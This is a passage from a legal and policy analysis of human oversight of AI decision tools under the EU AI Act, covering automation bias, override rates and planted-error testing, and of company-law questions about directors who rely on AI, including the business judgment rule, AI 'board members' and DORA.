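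The other experiments' relevance to boards depends on what the board is doing. In most companies, personnel or credit staff will oversee the AI system, and the JRC tested people in those professions. The findings apply less directly when directors themselves vote on the system's output.

Directors would probably miss more errors than the radiologists did. Experience in the task itself gave the radiologists some protection. A former chief executive who has made a dozen acquisitions may be good at questioning a valuation but no better than a beginner at judging a score that a model has derived from appraisals. The radiologists could also look at the mammogram, while directors who receive 60 names and scores have nothing to compare the scores with.

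Boards also decide as a group, but the participants in most of these experiments decided alone. Discussion seems to have helped the executives who forecast Nvidia's share price. It might help a board less if the chair has already praised the tool, or if each director assumes another has checked it.

Accountability could either reduce or increase automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list it among the factors that psychologists associate with the bias, along with tiredness, workload, training and screen design. A director who may have to defend a decision in court has a reason to examine it closely, but also a reason to follow the software, because following it can seem easier to defend than overriding it.

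Finally, boards rarely find out whether the employees they dismissed would have performed well, so they have few chances to learn when the tool is wrong. The experiments are therefore a good reason to expect that boards will miss errors, but they cannot show how many.

### Could the duty make things worse?

Green's second claim is that oversight rules legitimise bad systems and shift blame. In one of the article's examples, police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said the department had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the people who used it, but escaped most of the blame.

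A company could treat its junior analyst in the same way after losing a discrimination case, and the AI Act does little to protect overseers from their employers. But the Act avoids some of the problems Green describes. Its fines for oversight failures fall on providers and deployers, so a company can't pass its own liability to the analyst. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Article 14 also applies in addition to the requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, so a vendor can't excuse an inaccurate tool by pointing to the customer's reviewers.

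The criticism applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, because a decision falls outside its scope if a human is involved. Green warned that such rules give organisations a reason to add a person who rubber-stamps the output. The *SCHUFA* judgment has since made it harder to avoid Article 22 this way.

Green also discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a software-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that may never do so. A board minute recording that the tool "informed but did not determine" the dismissals has the same weakness.

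The claim about a false sense of security is plausible, but Green supports it with examples, not measurements. Green does not compare organisations that have oversight rules with similar ones that don't, to see which adopt worse systems. A board can test the claim on itself by asking whether it would still buy the tool if the reviewers caught only half of its errors. If not, the board needs evidence that they catch more.

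### Conditions under which oversight can work

Some researchers accept most of this evidence and ask what would have to change for oversight to work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, start from four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: the person has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for example), and wants to do the job properly.

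Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn similar ideas into a framework, which grew out of a seminar with researchers from law, psychology, computer science and other fields. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their preconditions amount to five questions, which a company could ask about the analyst who suspects that the tool undervalues part-time staff:

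- **Is the information available?** The analyst needs the scores of all 600 employees along with their working hours.
- **Can the overseer detect the problem?** Nobody will see it by reading one file at a time, so the software should compare the groups.
- **Can the overseer interpret it?** A gap of four points could be a flaw in the tool or a real difference in output.
- **Is the overseer able to act?** This includes skill and willingness as well as formal permission.
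- **Is the intervention feasible?** A stop button is of little use if the company has already sent the notices.

A single person will seldom meet all these conditions. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, another looks for patterns over days or weeks and gets the system changed, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. They applied this framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found that responsibility could easily be left to neither of them. The company with three reviewers has the same risk.

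Their framework is a sensible checklist. They tested it by filling it in for four areas of use, including hiring and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether it reduced harm. They concede that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that overseeing several interacting AI agents in real time may not be feasible. If a company replaces its ranking tool with a group of agents, its old oversight procedure may no longer work.

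Better interfaces could help with some of the problems. According to Green, asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. For the dismissals, that would mean reviewing every file properly but spending the most time on scores near the cut-off and employees with unusual records. The workshops recorded what participants wanted from an interface but did not show that it helped them catch more errors.

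Training has smaller effects. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with simulated AI hiring advice. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. That reduction is useful but leaves most of the bias in place. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that psychologists still dispute how well such tests predict behaviour.

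Green proposes moving the main check from individuals to institutions. Before a public agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Green would leave decisions that require a lot of discretion entirely to people if the algorithm is not trustworthy. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the JRC's EU Policy Lab, similarly recommends a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system, with continuous monitoring of the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

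A company has no equivalent of public approval, but its board could fill part of that role. The board could refuse to buy the ranking tool until management has run it on an earlier year's appraisals, with some errors added, and shown how many of those errors the reviewers found. This would be a better use of the directors' authority than voting on 60 names, because the test would happen before anyone's job depends on the result. The company would still need the overseers that Article 26(2) requires.

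### Override rates and planted errors

Companies often want a single number for the quality of oversight. The easiest to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change. A low rate looks like rubber-stamping, and Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

A low rate proves nothing by itself. Suppose three teams each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

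| Team | Errors by the tool | Overrides that were right | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 40 |

The override rate does not distinguish Team A, which is perfect, from Team B, which misses nine errors in ten, or Team C, which doubles the number of errors by overriding only correct recommendations. A high rate is no better as evidence of effective oversight, as the American judges show, and a target for overrides would encourage reviewers to reject sound results. The rate is still worth recording, because a sudden change could mean that the tool has changed or that the reviewers have stopped reading its results.

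To interpret the rate, a company has to know how many outputs were wrong, and it usually doesn't. Planting errors solves this problem because whoever plants them knows where they are. The experiment with the radiologists worked this way. It also suggests that the Spanish agency's proposed tests could be improved by starting with a run of correct scores, so that reviewers have time to become complacent.

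The company should also count false alarms. If a test uses 40 fictional files with five planted errors, a reviewer who catches four errors but also rejects 14 of the 35 sound scores is not a good overseer. Five errors are also too few to measure anyone precisely. Catching four is statistically consistent with a true detection rate from under 30% to over 99%, so the company should combine results from several rounds before it draws conclusions. Reviewers who know they are being tested will also probably try harder than they do in their daily work.

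An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, called for mandatory tests of human oversight. Its example was the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Nobody could have taken over in that time, and a realistic test would have shown this. The final Act does not expressly require such tests of overseers.

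Repeated tests of reviewers would be useful even for a very good tool. Bauer argues that people lose the ability to oversee a good system because they get little practice at correcting it, and that the system's output doesn't show this loss. A company that tests its reviewers only when it buys the tool may not notice the decline.

### Does the Act require awareness or less bias?

Article 14(4)(b) requires the vendor to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but does not mention reducing it. Laux and Ruschemeier, who have examined Article 14's requirements most closely, believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

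Read literally, the Act might require only that the vendor put a notice in the instructions. The legislators chose weak wording, perhaps because scientists are still unsure what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI and how to prevent it. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and breaching it can lead to a large fine, so a vendor can reasonably argue that the Act should not be read to require more than its wording states.

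Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading. The first paragraph of Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and they argue that this word loses its meaning if nobody checks whether a warning has any effect. They would therefore interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

They are probably right about the result, although it isn't written in point (b). A vendor that prints a warning may satisfy point (b) and still breach the first paragraph if its interface leads most reviewers to accept whatever they see. The experiments support this view. The JRC's participants knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and it influenced them anyway. This is an imperfect test, because the warning was about the system's bias rather than their own, but it gives little reason to think that a warning in a manual would work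 better.

The Act also places this duty on the provider, who controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer decides how many files each reviewer has to read, which affects how tired they get. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must address the causes they control, since Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and support. A company could contest this because Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias, but it would struggle to explain how a reviewer with 200 files a day has the necessary support.

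Enforcement would be hard on either reading, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and how quickly they approved each case. Time stamps showing 60 approvals in two minutes would be strong evidence. Results from tests with planted errors would be even stronger, so a company should keep any good results it has.

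Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a vendor that considers its hiring tool fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result is unfair by the vendor's measure. But an overseer might accept it, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the vendor's threshold. One more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. If people cannot agree that an output was wrong, it is very hard to prove that an overseer relied on it too much.

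The Act warns against following AI too readily but does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject AI advice too readily, which the JRC found in its experiment. Losing a job because a recruiter overrode a fair recommendation is as bad for an applicant as losing it because of a biased tool. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred human errors to transferring power to machines, but they warn that vendors might respond to the Act by encouraging overseers to reject too many AI recommendations.

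Article 14 also does not cover systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules because they only compare finished human assessments with past decisions, even though the people who review their results can suffer from automation bias like anyone else. The Commission expects meaningful review in such cases, but this only partly makes up for the missing protection.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. The requirements would then improve with the evidence. The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, so it could still include this. Until then, a cautious vendor should test its screens on real reviewers and give customers the results.

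## Company law on directors who rely on AI

The AI Act would not stop a board from letting software decide how much to bid for a competitor, because acquisitions are not on its list of high-risk uses. Any limit has to come from company law, which in the EU is mostly national. It determines who can be a director, what directors can delegate and when they are liable for a bad decision. Legislators and courts developed nearly all of these rules for boards that take advice from people, so how they apply to AI is often uncertain.

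### Who can be a director

Under section 76(3) of the German Stock Corporation Act, only a natural person with full legal capacity can sit on a public company's management board. Section 100 sets the same condition for the supervisory board. A German public company therefore cannot appoint an AI system or another company to either board.

French law is more flexible because it allows a company to be a director of a public company that has a single board, as long as it names a permanent representative. That person has the same duties and the same civil and criminal liability as a director. An AI system still cannot be a director, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. Mozzarelli and Schneider conclude from this that no EU company could have a "robo-director".

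The French rule allows a workaround. A firm could set up a company that only runs an AI model, have it elected to the board, and tell its permanent representative to vote as the model recommends. But the representative would be personally liable for those votes, so a sensible representative would want to examine each recommendation before voting.

Legislators could give AI systems legal personality, but Mozzarelli and Schneider doubt that this would be enough, because a director has to be accountable and software cannot fear a lawsuit or feel bound by a duty. They apply to AI the old complaint that companies have no soul to damn and no body to kick. The comparison partly weakens their argument, since the law made companies legal persons anyway. However, a company has assets and human directors, while an AI system has neither. Compulsory insurance could compensate shareholders for the system's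 mistakes, but it would not give the system itself a reason to be careful.

### Algorithms that have joined boards

In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in life sciences, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. According to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, VITAL was the board's sixth member and voted on investments as the other members did. It scanned companies' finances, clinical trials and intellectual property, and had already helped approve two investments, but Charles Groome of the firm said it was "not what you'd call AI at this stage".

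VITAL was never legally a director. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, says the board treated it as a member "with observer status" (Appier, *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, a reposted press article from 2017). The human directors had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL did not support. They kept all the legal duties of directors, and Mozzarelli and Schneider compare them to caretakers who were liable for the algorithm's shortcomings. The firm had stopped using VITAL by 2019 (Fortune, 2019).

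So the board's own policy gave VITAL a veto. That may have been a reasonable way to use VITAL, because Kaminskiy says the data predicted failure better than success. He also credits VITAL with saving the fund from bankruptcy by keeping it out of "overhyped projects", but this is hard to verify because the fund did not make the investments that VITAL rejected.

The board with €400 million to spend could adopt a similar policy of never bidding more than its AI system's valuation. Company law would probably allow this if the directors had good reasons for the limit and remained free to change it.

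In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025)). According to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025), SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. Its first meeting was in October, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year (Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025)).

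The fund's announcement gives no legal basis for SKAI's vote and doesn't specify what happens, or who is liable, if that vote decides the result. The news agency Fergana asks whether the appointment is a publicity stunt. In the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, the fund's chief executive has since described SKAI as a corporate AI "ecosystem" that includes a data platform, which sounds more like office software than a director.

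Calling SKAI "independent" is also generous. An independent director is supposed to have no significant ties to the company, but SKAI draws on the fund's documents and its board decisions since 2008, and runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's portfolio companies. It might be good at detecting when the board contradicts its earlier decisions, but it is a poor substitute for an outsider's opinion.

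A German or French company could let an AI system comment at every board meeting but could not count the system's vote. If a resolution passed only because of that vote, a dissenting director or shareholder would have strong grounds to challenge the resolution.

### Delegating preparation and delegating judgment

Directors may leave much of the work behind a decision to others, such as employees who collect the figures, banks that value takeover targets and lawyers who draft contracts. Montagnani and Passador (2026) accept in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that company law has never required directors to perform every task themselves.

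Directors must still make the decision. Section 76(1) of the German Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility. German lawyers infer from this that the board cannot hand over fundamental decisions to anyone else, whether an employee, a consultant or another company. It can delegate the work of preparing those decisions and carrying them out. There is no obvious reason why a board could hand fundamental decisions to software when it cannot hand them to a consultant.

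In the acquisition, an AI system does preparatory work when it analyses the competitor's accounts, models several scenarios and proposes a price. The directors still have to decide whether the company should own the competitor, how much risk it can bear and what it should pay.

A system that submits the bids itself is harder to classify. If the board has chosen the target, set a maximum price and an expiry date, and arranged the financing, the system is only executing the board's decision. But if the board tells the system to find and buy any suitable competitor for up to €400 million, the board has delegated the decision. A German management board that did this would probably breach its duties, even if the acquisition turned out well.

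A more common problem in practice is that the board votes on the system's proposal without examining it. The directors have formally made the decision, but they may not have made it carefully enough for the business judgment rule to protect them.

### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and on an informed basis, even if the company loses money. The EU has no such rule of its own, although the corporate governance magazine Board Agenda refers to "the EU's business judgment rule". Each member state has its own law on directors' liability.

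Germany has written the rule into section 93(1) of its Stock Corporation Act. A member of the management board does not breach their duty if they could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. The rule covers only business decisions. It does not protect directors who break the law, and directors with a conflict of interest generally cannot rely on it.

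If the board buys the competitor for €400 million and it turns out to be worth €250 million, the loss alone does not make the directors liable. But under section 93(2), German directors have to prove that they acted with proper care. They would have to explain what data the AI system used, what it left out, how much the price depended on its assumptions and whether anyone compared the price with another valuation. Showing that the system had processed 10,000 documents would not be enough, because the directors themselves need adequate information.

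Directors need to know enough about the proposed price to have a reason for paying it, but they do not need to understand how the AI model works internally. Few directors could rebuild an investment bank's valuation model either.

AI can also hide a conflict of interest. Montagnani and Passador describe a system that recommends acquisitions to a board. One of the directors partly owns the system's vendor, and its training data subtly favours targets that suit that director. The other directors might see only a neutral-looking score. Montagnani and Passador therefore suggest that directors should disclose any interest in the target, and also any influence over, or benefit from, the AI systems the board uses.

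### Can an AI system be an adviser?

Directors sometimes rely on advice as a defence, arguing that they broke the law only because an expert told them that their plan was legal. The leading German case is *ISION*, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2011. The insolvency administrator of an internet company had sued people who formerly sat on its boards over an unlawful share issue. The Court held that a director who lacks the necessary legal expertise can rely on advice only under these conditions:

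1. The director fully explains the company's circumstances to the adviser and discloses the necessary documents.
2. The adviser is an independent professional who is qualified to answer the question.
3. The director carefully checks whether the advice is plausible.

The directors of the €400 million company might ask an AI system whether they have to notify a competition authority before completing the acquisition. They could meet the condition on disclosure by giving it all the relevant documents, and the records of the exchange might make this easier to prove than with a human adviser. But the system could miss something that a good lawyer would probably ask about, such as a side agreement with a major customer that nobody thought to upload.

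The condition on qualifications is a bigger obstacle. The Court's term for a professional means a member of a regulated profession, such as a lawyer or an auditor. An AI system has no licence, professional duties or liability insurance. The directors could argue that a high score on legal tests is better evidence of ability than a licence, but a court would have to depart from the wording of *ISION* to accept this.

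In a 2015 judgment, the same Court explained that an adviser is independent if nobody has influenced the result of the advice, so even an in-house lawyer can qualify. This test could suit AI well, because a director who asks a chatbot to explain why no notification is necessary has already suggested the answer. The vendor's interests matter too. In *Del Monte*, a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, faulted directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest without questioning them properly. Montagnani and Passador cite the case and expect courts to require similar diligence when an AI vendor's commercial interests may differ from the company's.

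The 2015 judgment also makes the plausibility check fairly easy. Directors have to check that the adviser had the necessary information, took it into account and gave consistent answers to the questions a layperson would ask, but they do not have to repeat the legal analysis. An AI system can pass this check and still be wrong, because it can write a fluent, consistent opinion that cites a nonexistent judgment. A careful director would at least have someone verify the sources cited in AI advice.

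An AI system therefore probably cannot replace the lawyer under *ISION*, but the lawyer can use one. If a competition lawyer uses AI to research the question, checks the result and signs the opinion, the directors are relying on the lawyer.

The tests in *ISION* apply to legal questions. For business questions, such as what the competitor is worth, section 93(1) requires adequate information but does not specify who or what must provide it. An AI valuation can be part of that information, but whether it is enough depends on the stakes. For a €400 million acquisition, most boards would be unwise to rely on a single valuation from any source.

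### Why monitoring may fail for strategic decisions

Even a board that tries to supervise its AI carefully may not be able to do so, according to Mozzarelli and Schneider. They argue that monitoring suits routine decisions but fails for strategic ones:

1. For a routine decision, people set the criteria in advance in a protocol. A monitor can check whether the machine applied it correctly.
2. A strategic decision has no precise protocol. Directors can frame it in many ways that lead to different results, and none of these is mathematically right.
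3. The monitor therefore has no standard for checking the output. A calculation can be exact and still lead to a bad decision because it ignores something important.
4. Company law usually copes with this uncertainty by controlling how people decide, for example through personal liability and collective decisions. These controls do not work on software.
5. A human monitor would have to make up for the missing standard as well as the missing controls, which is too much to ask.

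Mozzarelli and Schneider's examples of routine decisions include high-frequency trading and checks for money laundering. They count choosing directors as a strategic decision. An algorithm might compare two candidates' careers perfectly but overlook that the two could not work together. Mozzarelli and Schneider compare an overloaded human monitor to the driver of a self-driving car that hands back control just before a crash.

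The most persuasive point is that many of company law's controls are missing when an AI system chooses a bid and the board adopts it. When nine directors debate a bid, they can change one another's minds, each risks their reputation, and the minutes show a court how they reached their decision. If the AI system chooses, liability still gives the directors a reason to be careful, but it does not influence the system.

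The argument divides routine from strategic decisions too sharply, and Mozzarelli and Schneider themselves describe a continuum. A merger includes many routine tasks that a person can monitor, for example by checking whether a valuation uses the right accounts, converts currencies correctly and counts the target's debts. Such checks cannot establish whether the board should buy the competitor at all. Mozzarelli and Schneider accept that boards can delegate the routine tasks to AI.

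Their claim that AI becomes less accurate in strategic decisions is also hard to reconcile with their view that these decisions have no right answer. Human directors have no protocol for mergers either, and shareholders judge those directors by results. How often a firm makes a type of decision may matter more than whether the decision is strategic. A venture fund that makes 200 similar investments can compare the AI's choices with those of its staff, while a manufacturer that buys one competitor in ten years has almost nothing to compare.

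Part of the argument is also dated. Mozzarelli and Schneider contrast versatile human directors with AI that works only in a narrow field, and write that language models produce less reliable content than people do. General-purpose models can now analyse a target's accounts, contracts and market in a single task, which weakens the argument about versatility but not the one about accountability.

Mozzarelli and Schneider also discuss scholars who are more optimistic about AI on boards. Some of these scholars expect it to reduce conflicts of interest, since software gains nothing from a bonus or a larger company, and think it could make independent directors unnecessary. Martin Petrin, a company-law scholar, imagines "fused" boards in which an algorithm replicates the knowledge, diversity and independence that now require a group of people. Mozzarelli and Schneider reply that a board's decision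 is more than the average of its members' opinions, and that algorithms do not respond to the incentives that shape human views.

Other scholars call the optimists' view a "tech nirvana fallacy", because people with their own interests still choose and configure the software. This seems right about conflicts of interest, since a chief executive who wants to buy a competitor can choose the vendor, the data and the question. But the optimists have a point about consistency, because a board could benefit from an AI system that produces the same awkward objections whoever proposes the deal.

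Mozzarelli and Schneider suggest that a decision made with AI should be legally equivalent to one made without it. If a board would normally want two independent valuations and a proper debate before spending €400 million, it should not settle for less because one of the valuations came from an AI system. They leave the detailed criteria to future research. They do not want to ban AI from strategic decisions, partly because people would use it secretly. They cite a survey of 14,000 workers in which more than a quarter used AI at work, over half of them without formal approval.

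### When courts should defer to directors

Montagnani and Passador start from the courts' reasons for leaving business decisions alone. Their argument has these premises:

- Courts defer to directors because directors, even when they are wrong, are the authors of their decisions.
- Boards increasingly rely on opaque AI systems that they neither fully understand nor seriously question.
- If such a system's output replaces the directors' judgment, they are no longer the authors of the decision in any meaningful sense.

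Some scholars conclude that courts should defer to directors only where AI informs human judgment and does not replace it. Otherwise, the business judgment rule would protect directors who had given up their role.

Montagnani and Passador ask for "cognitive adequacy", meaning that directors know which questions to ask, or get help from someone who does. Directors would not need to understand the code. A board could show that it meets this standard with records of its deliberations, a procedure for reporting strange outputs, and notes of when directors disagreed with the AI system.

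They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company whose AI system gradually moves staff from rural areas to cities. Profits rise, and the board is pleased. The directors may have approved every budget, but they never decided to withdraw from rural areas. Months later, a parliamentary inquiry finds that the company has excluded whole regions, and the directors cannot explain how the system's parameters were set or what values they reflected.

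Board Agenda reports a stronger version of the argument. In a blog post, Passador and Montagnani propose a "BJR 2.0" that protects "only those who can demonstrate informed stewardship", but in their paper they say they do not want to reform the business judgment rule. The difference would matter most in Delaware, where courts presume that directors acted properly and the claimant must rebut that presumption. Under the stronger version, directors who used AI would apparently have to prove their case first. This would matter less in Germany, where directors already bear the burden of proof.

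One objection is that courts have other reasons to defer to directors. Judges are not business experts, they assess a deal already knowing how it turned out, and directors who fear liability for every loss may avoid sensible risks. These reasons still apply when a board uses AI. For example, a judge is no better at valuing a competitor when the directors used AI to value it. Montagnani and Passador could correctly answer that courts can examine how a board used AI without valuing the company themselves, so their argument supports closer scrutiny of the board's process but not of the deal price.

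It is also hard to tell when a tool informs directors' judgment and when it replaces it. Boards have long relied on actuaries' models and engineers' reports that most directors cannot evaluate. Montagnani and Passador consider AI different in kind because it can shift where judgment takes place, but a dominant chief executive or a trusted investment bank can do that too. Perhaps AI only makes an old problem more common, and the same standard should apply to all these influences.

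Montagnani and Passador's remedy could also increase paperwork more than it improves judgment. They warn that documents and audits can become "rituals of verification", yet their evidence of good oversight consists largely of documents. A board could have an AI system write convincing minutes of a debate that hardly took place. Courts would have to test the records, for example by asking a director in the witness box why the board rejected a lower price.

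Montagnani and Passador suggest that as AI becomes standard in risk analysis, failing to use it may itself become a breach of duty. Directors would then risk liability both for ignoring AI and for relying on it too much. This is manageable if courts require only a reasoned choice. A board that considers an AI valuation and rejects it for stated reasons should be as safe from liability as one that accepts it after proper scrutiny.

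Some practitioners see no need for a new theory. Domenica Lista, a board secretary writing for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, argues that existing German, Italian and British law already prevents directors from delegating judgment to a system they neither understand nor supervise. She is probably right about the principle, but she goes too far when she writes that a board that documents its deliberations on AI will fall within the business judgment rule, because documents do not help a board that acted in bad faith or had a conflict of interest.

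### Does the AI Act raise the standard of care?

The AI Act can affect directors' duties in two ways, although it does not regulate them. The clearer one arises when a company uses a high-risk system, such as a tool that ranks employees for dismissal. Directors have to ensure that their company obeys the law, including its duty to assign people to oversee the system. The business judgment rule would not protect a board that knowingly ignored this duty to save money. If the company were then fined, it might try to recover the money from the directors, although national laws differ on whether it can.

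The Act could also influence what courts consider careful conduct in general. Kostakis Bouzoukas writes in *Digital Governance After the AI Act*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the Act does not rewrite the board's duty of oversight but indicates what a reasonable governance system contains. Bouzoukas recommends that a board assign AI to a committee, hold one senior executive accountable, receive regular figures on systems and incidents, and check that management has set workable thresholds for reporting incidents to the committee. These recommendations are sensible for companies subject to the Act, and none requires directors to approve individual models.

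Montagnani and Passador expect the Act to influence how courts judge boards even where the Act does not apply. They compare this with Delaware's duty of oversight, under which directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up and monitor a reporting system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI system that sets most of a lender's interest rates could be as central to the lender's business as food safety is to an ice-cream maker's.

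Courts have good reasons to be cautious about using Article 14 to judge whether directors took enough care. The legislators limited mandatory oversight to high-risk systems and dropped a proposed principle that would have covered all AI. If a court held that directors were careless because nobody oversaw their valuation tool to the standard in Article 14, it would reintroduce through company law what the legislators left out. In addition, Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is not a natural standard for protecting shareholders' money.

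Montagnani and Passador also overstate some of the Act's requirements. They write as if every company that uses a high-risk system had to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, but most private employers do not have to do this for a personnel tool. A court that borrowed from the Act would need to check its requirements.

The Act will probably have a modest effect on company law. Its oversight rules cover automation bias and the need for overseers to understand a system's limits, so directors will find it harder to claim that nobody could have known about these problems. A court could treat the rules as evidence of what a careful board knows, without requiring an overseer for every AI system. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

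### DORA and the management body

EU financial law gives one example of a direct duty on directors. Article 5 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing the risks of its information and communication technology (ICT). The Act has applied to banks, insurers, most fund managers and many other financial firms since January 2025.

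Under DORA, the management body must approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for ICT risk, set aside a budget for them, and approve a policy on outside technology providers. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. Member states must let supervisors penalise individual members of the body, under conditions set by national law. Mozzarelli and Schneider see this as the main difference from the AI Act, because DORA turns the supervision of technology into a matter of corporate governance.

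| | AI Act, for high-risk systems | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The provider and the deployer, which assigns individual overseers | The financial firm, with ultimate responsibility resting on its management body |
| Which systems | Those with a high-risk purpose | The firm's ICT systems, whatever their purpose |
| Which risks | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Failures, attacks and other threats to the firm's technology |
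| What directors must know | Nothing specific, unless a director is an overseer | Enough to understand and assess ICT risk |

DORA therefore covers a bank's acquisition software even though Article 14 does not. If a data feed fails and the bank's AI system values a competitor using last year's accounts, this is an ICT risk, and the management body has to ensure that the bank can detect and deal with such failures. If the data are correct and the system works as designed but greatly overestimates the merger's savings, DORA probably does not cover the mistake, because it defines ICT risk in terms of the security of systems and the processes that depend on them. The directors' responsibility for paying too much would again depend on company law.

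For this reason, Mozzarelli and Schneider do not consider DORA a solution for strategic decisions. They object that, like the AI Act, it regulates technology as a product. Even so, a similar provision for AI in other industries would have some value. Although it would not settle whether €400 million is too much, it would make clear that the board cannot leave AI entirely to the IT department, and it would require directors to learn enough to question what they are told.
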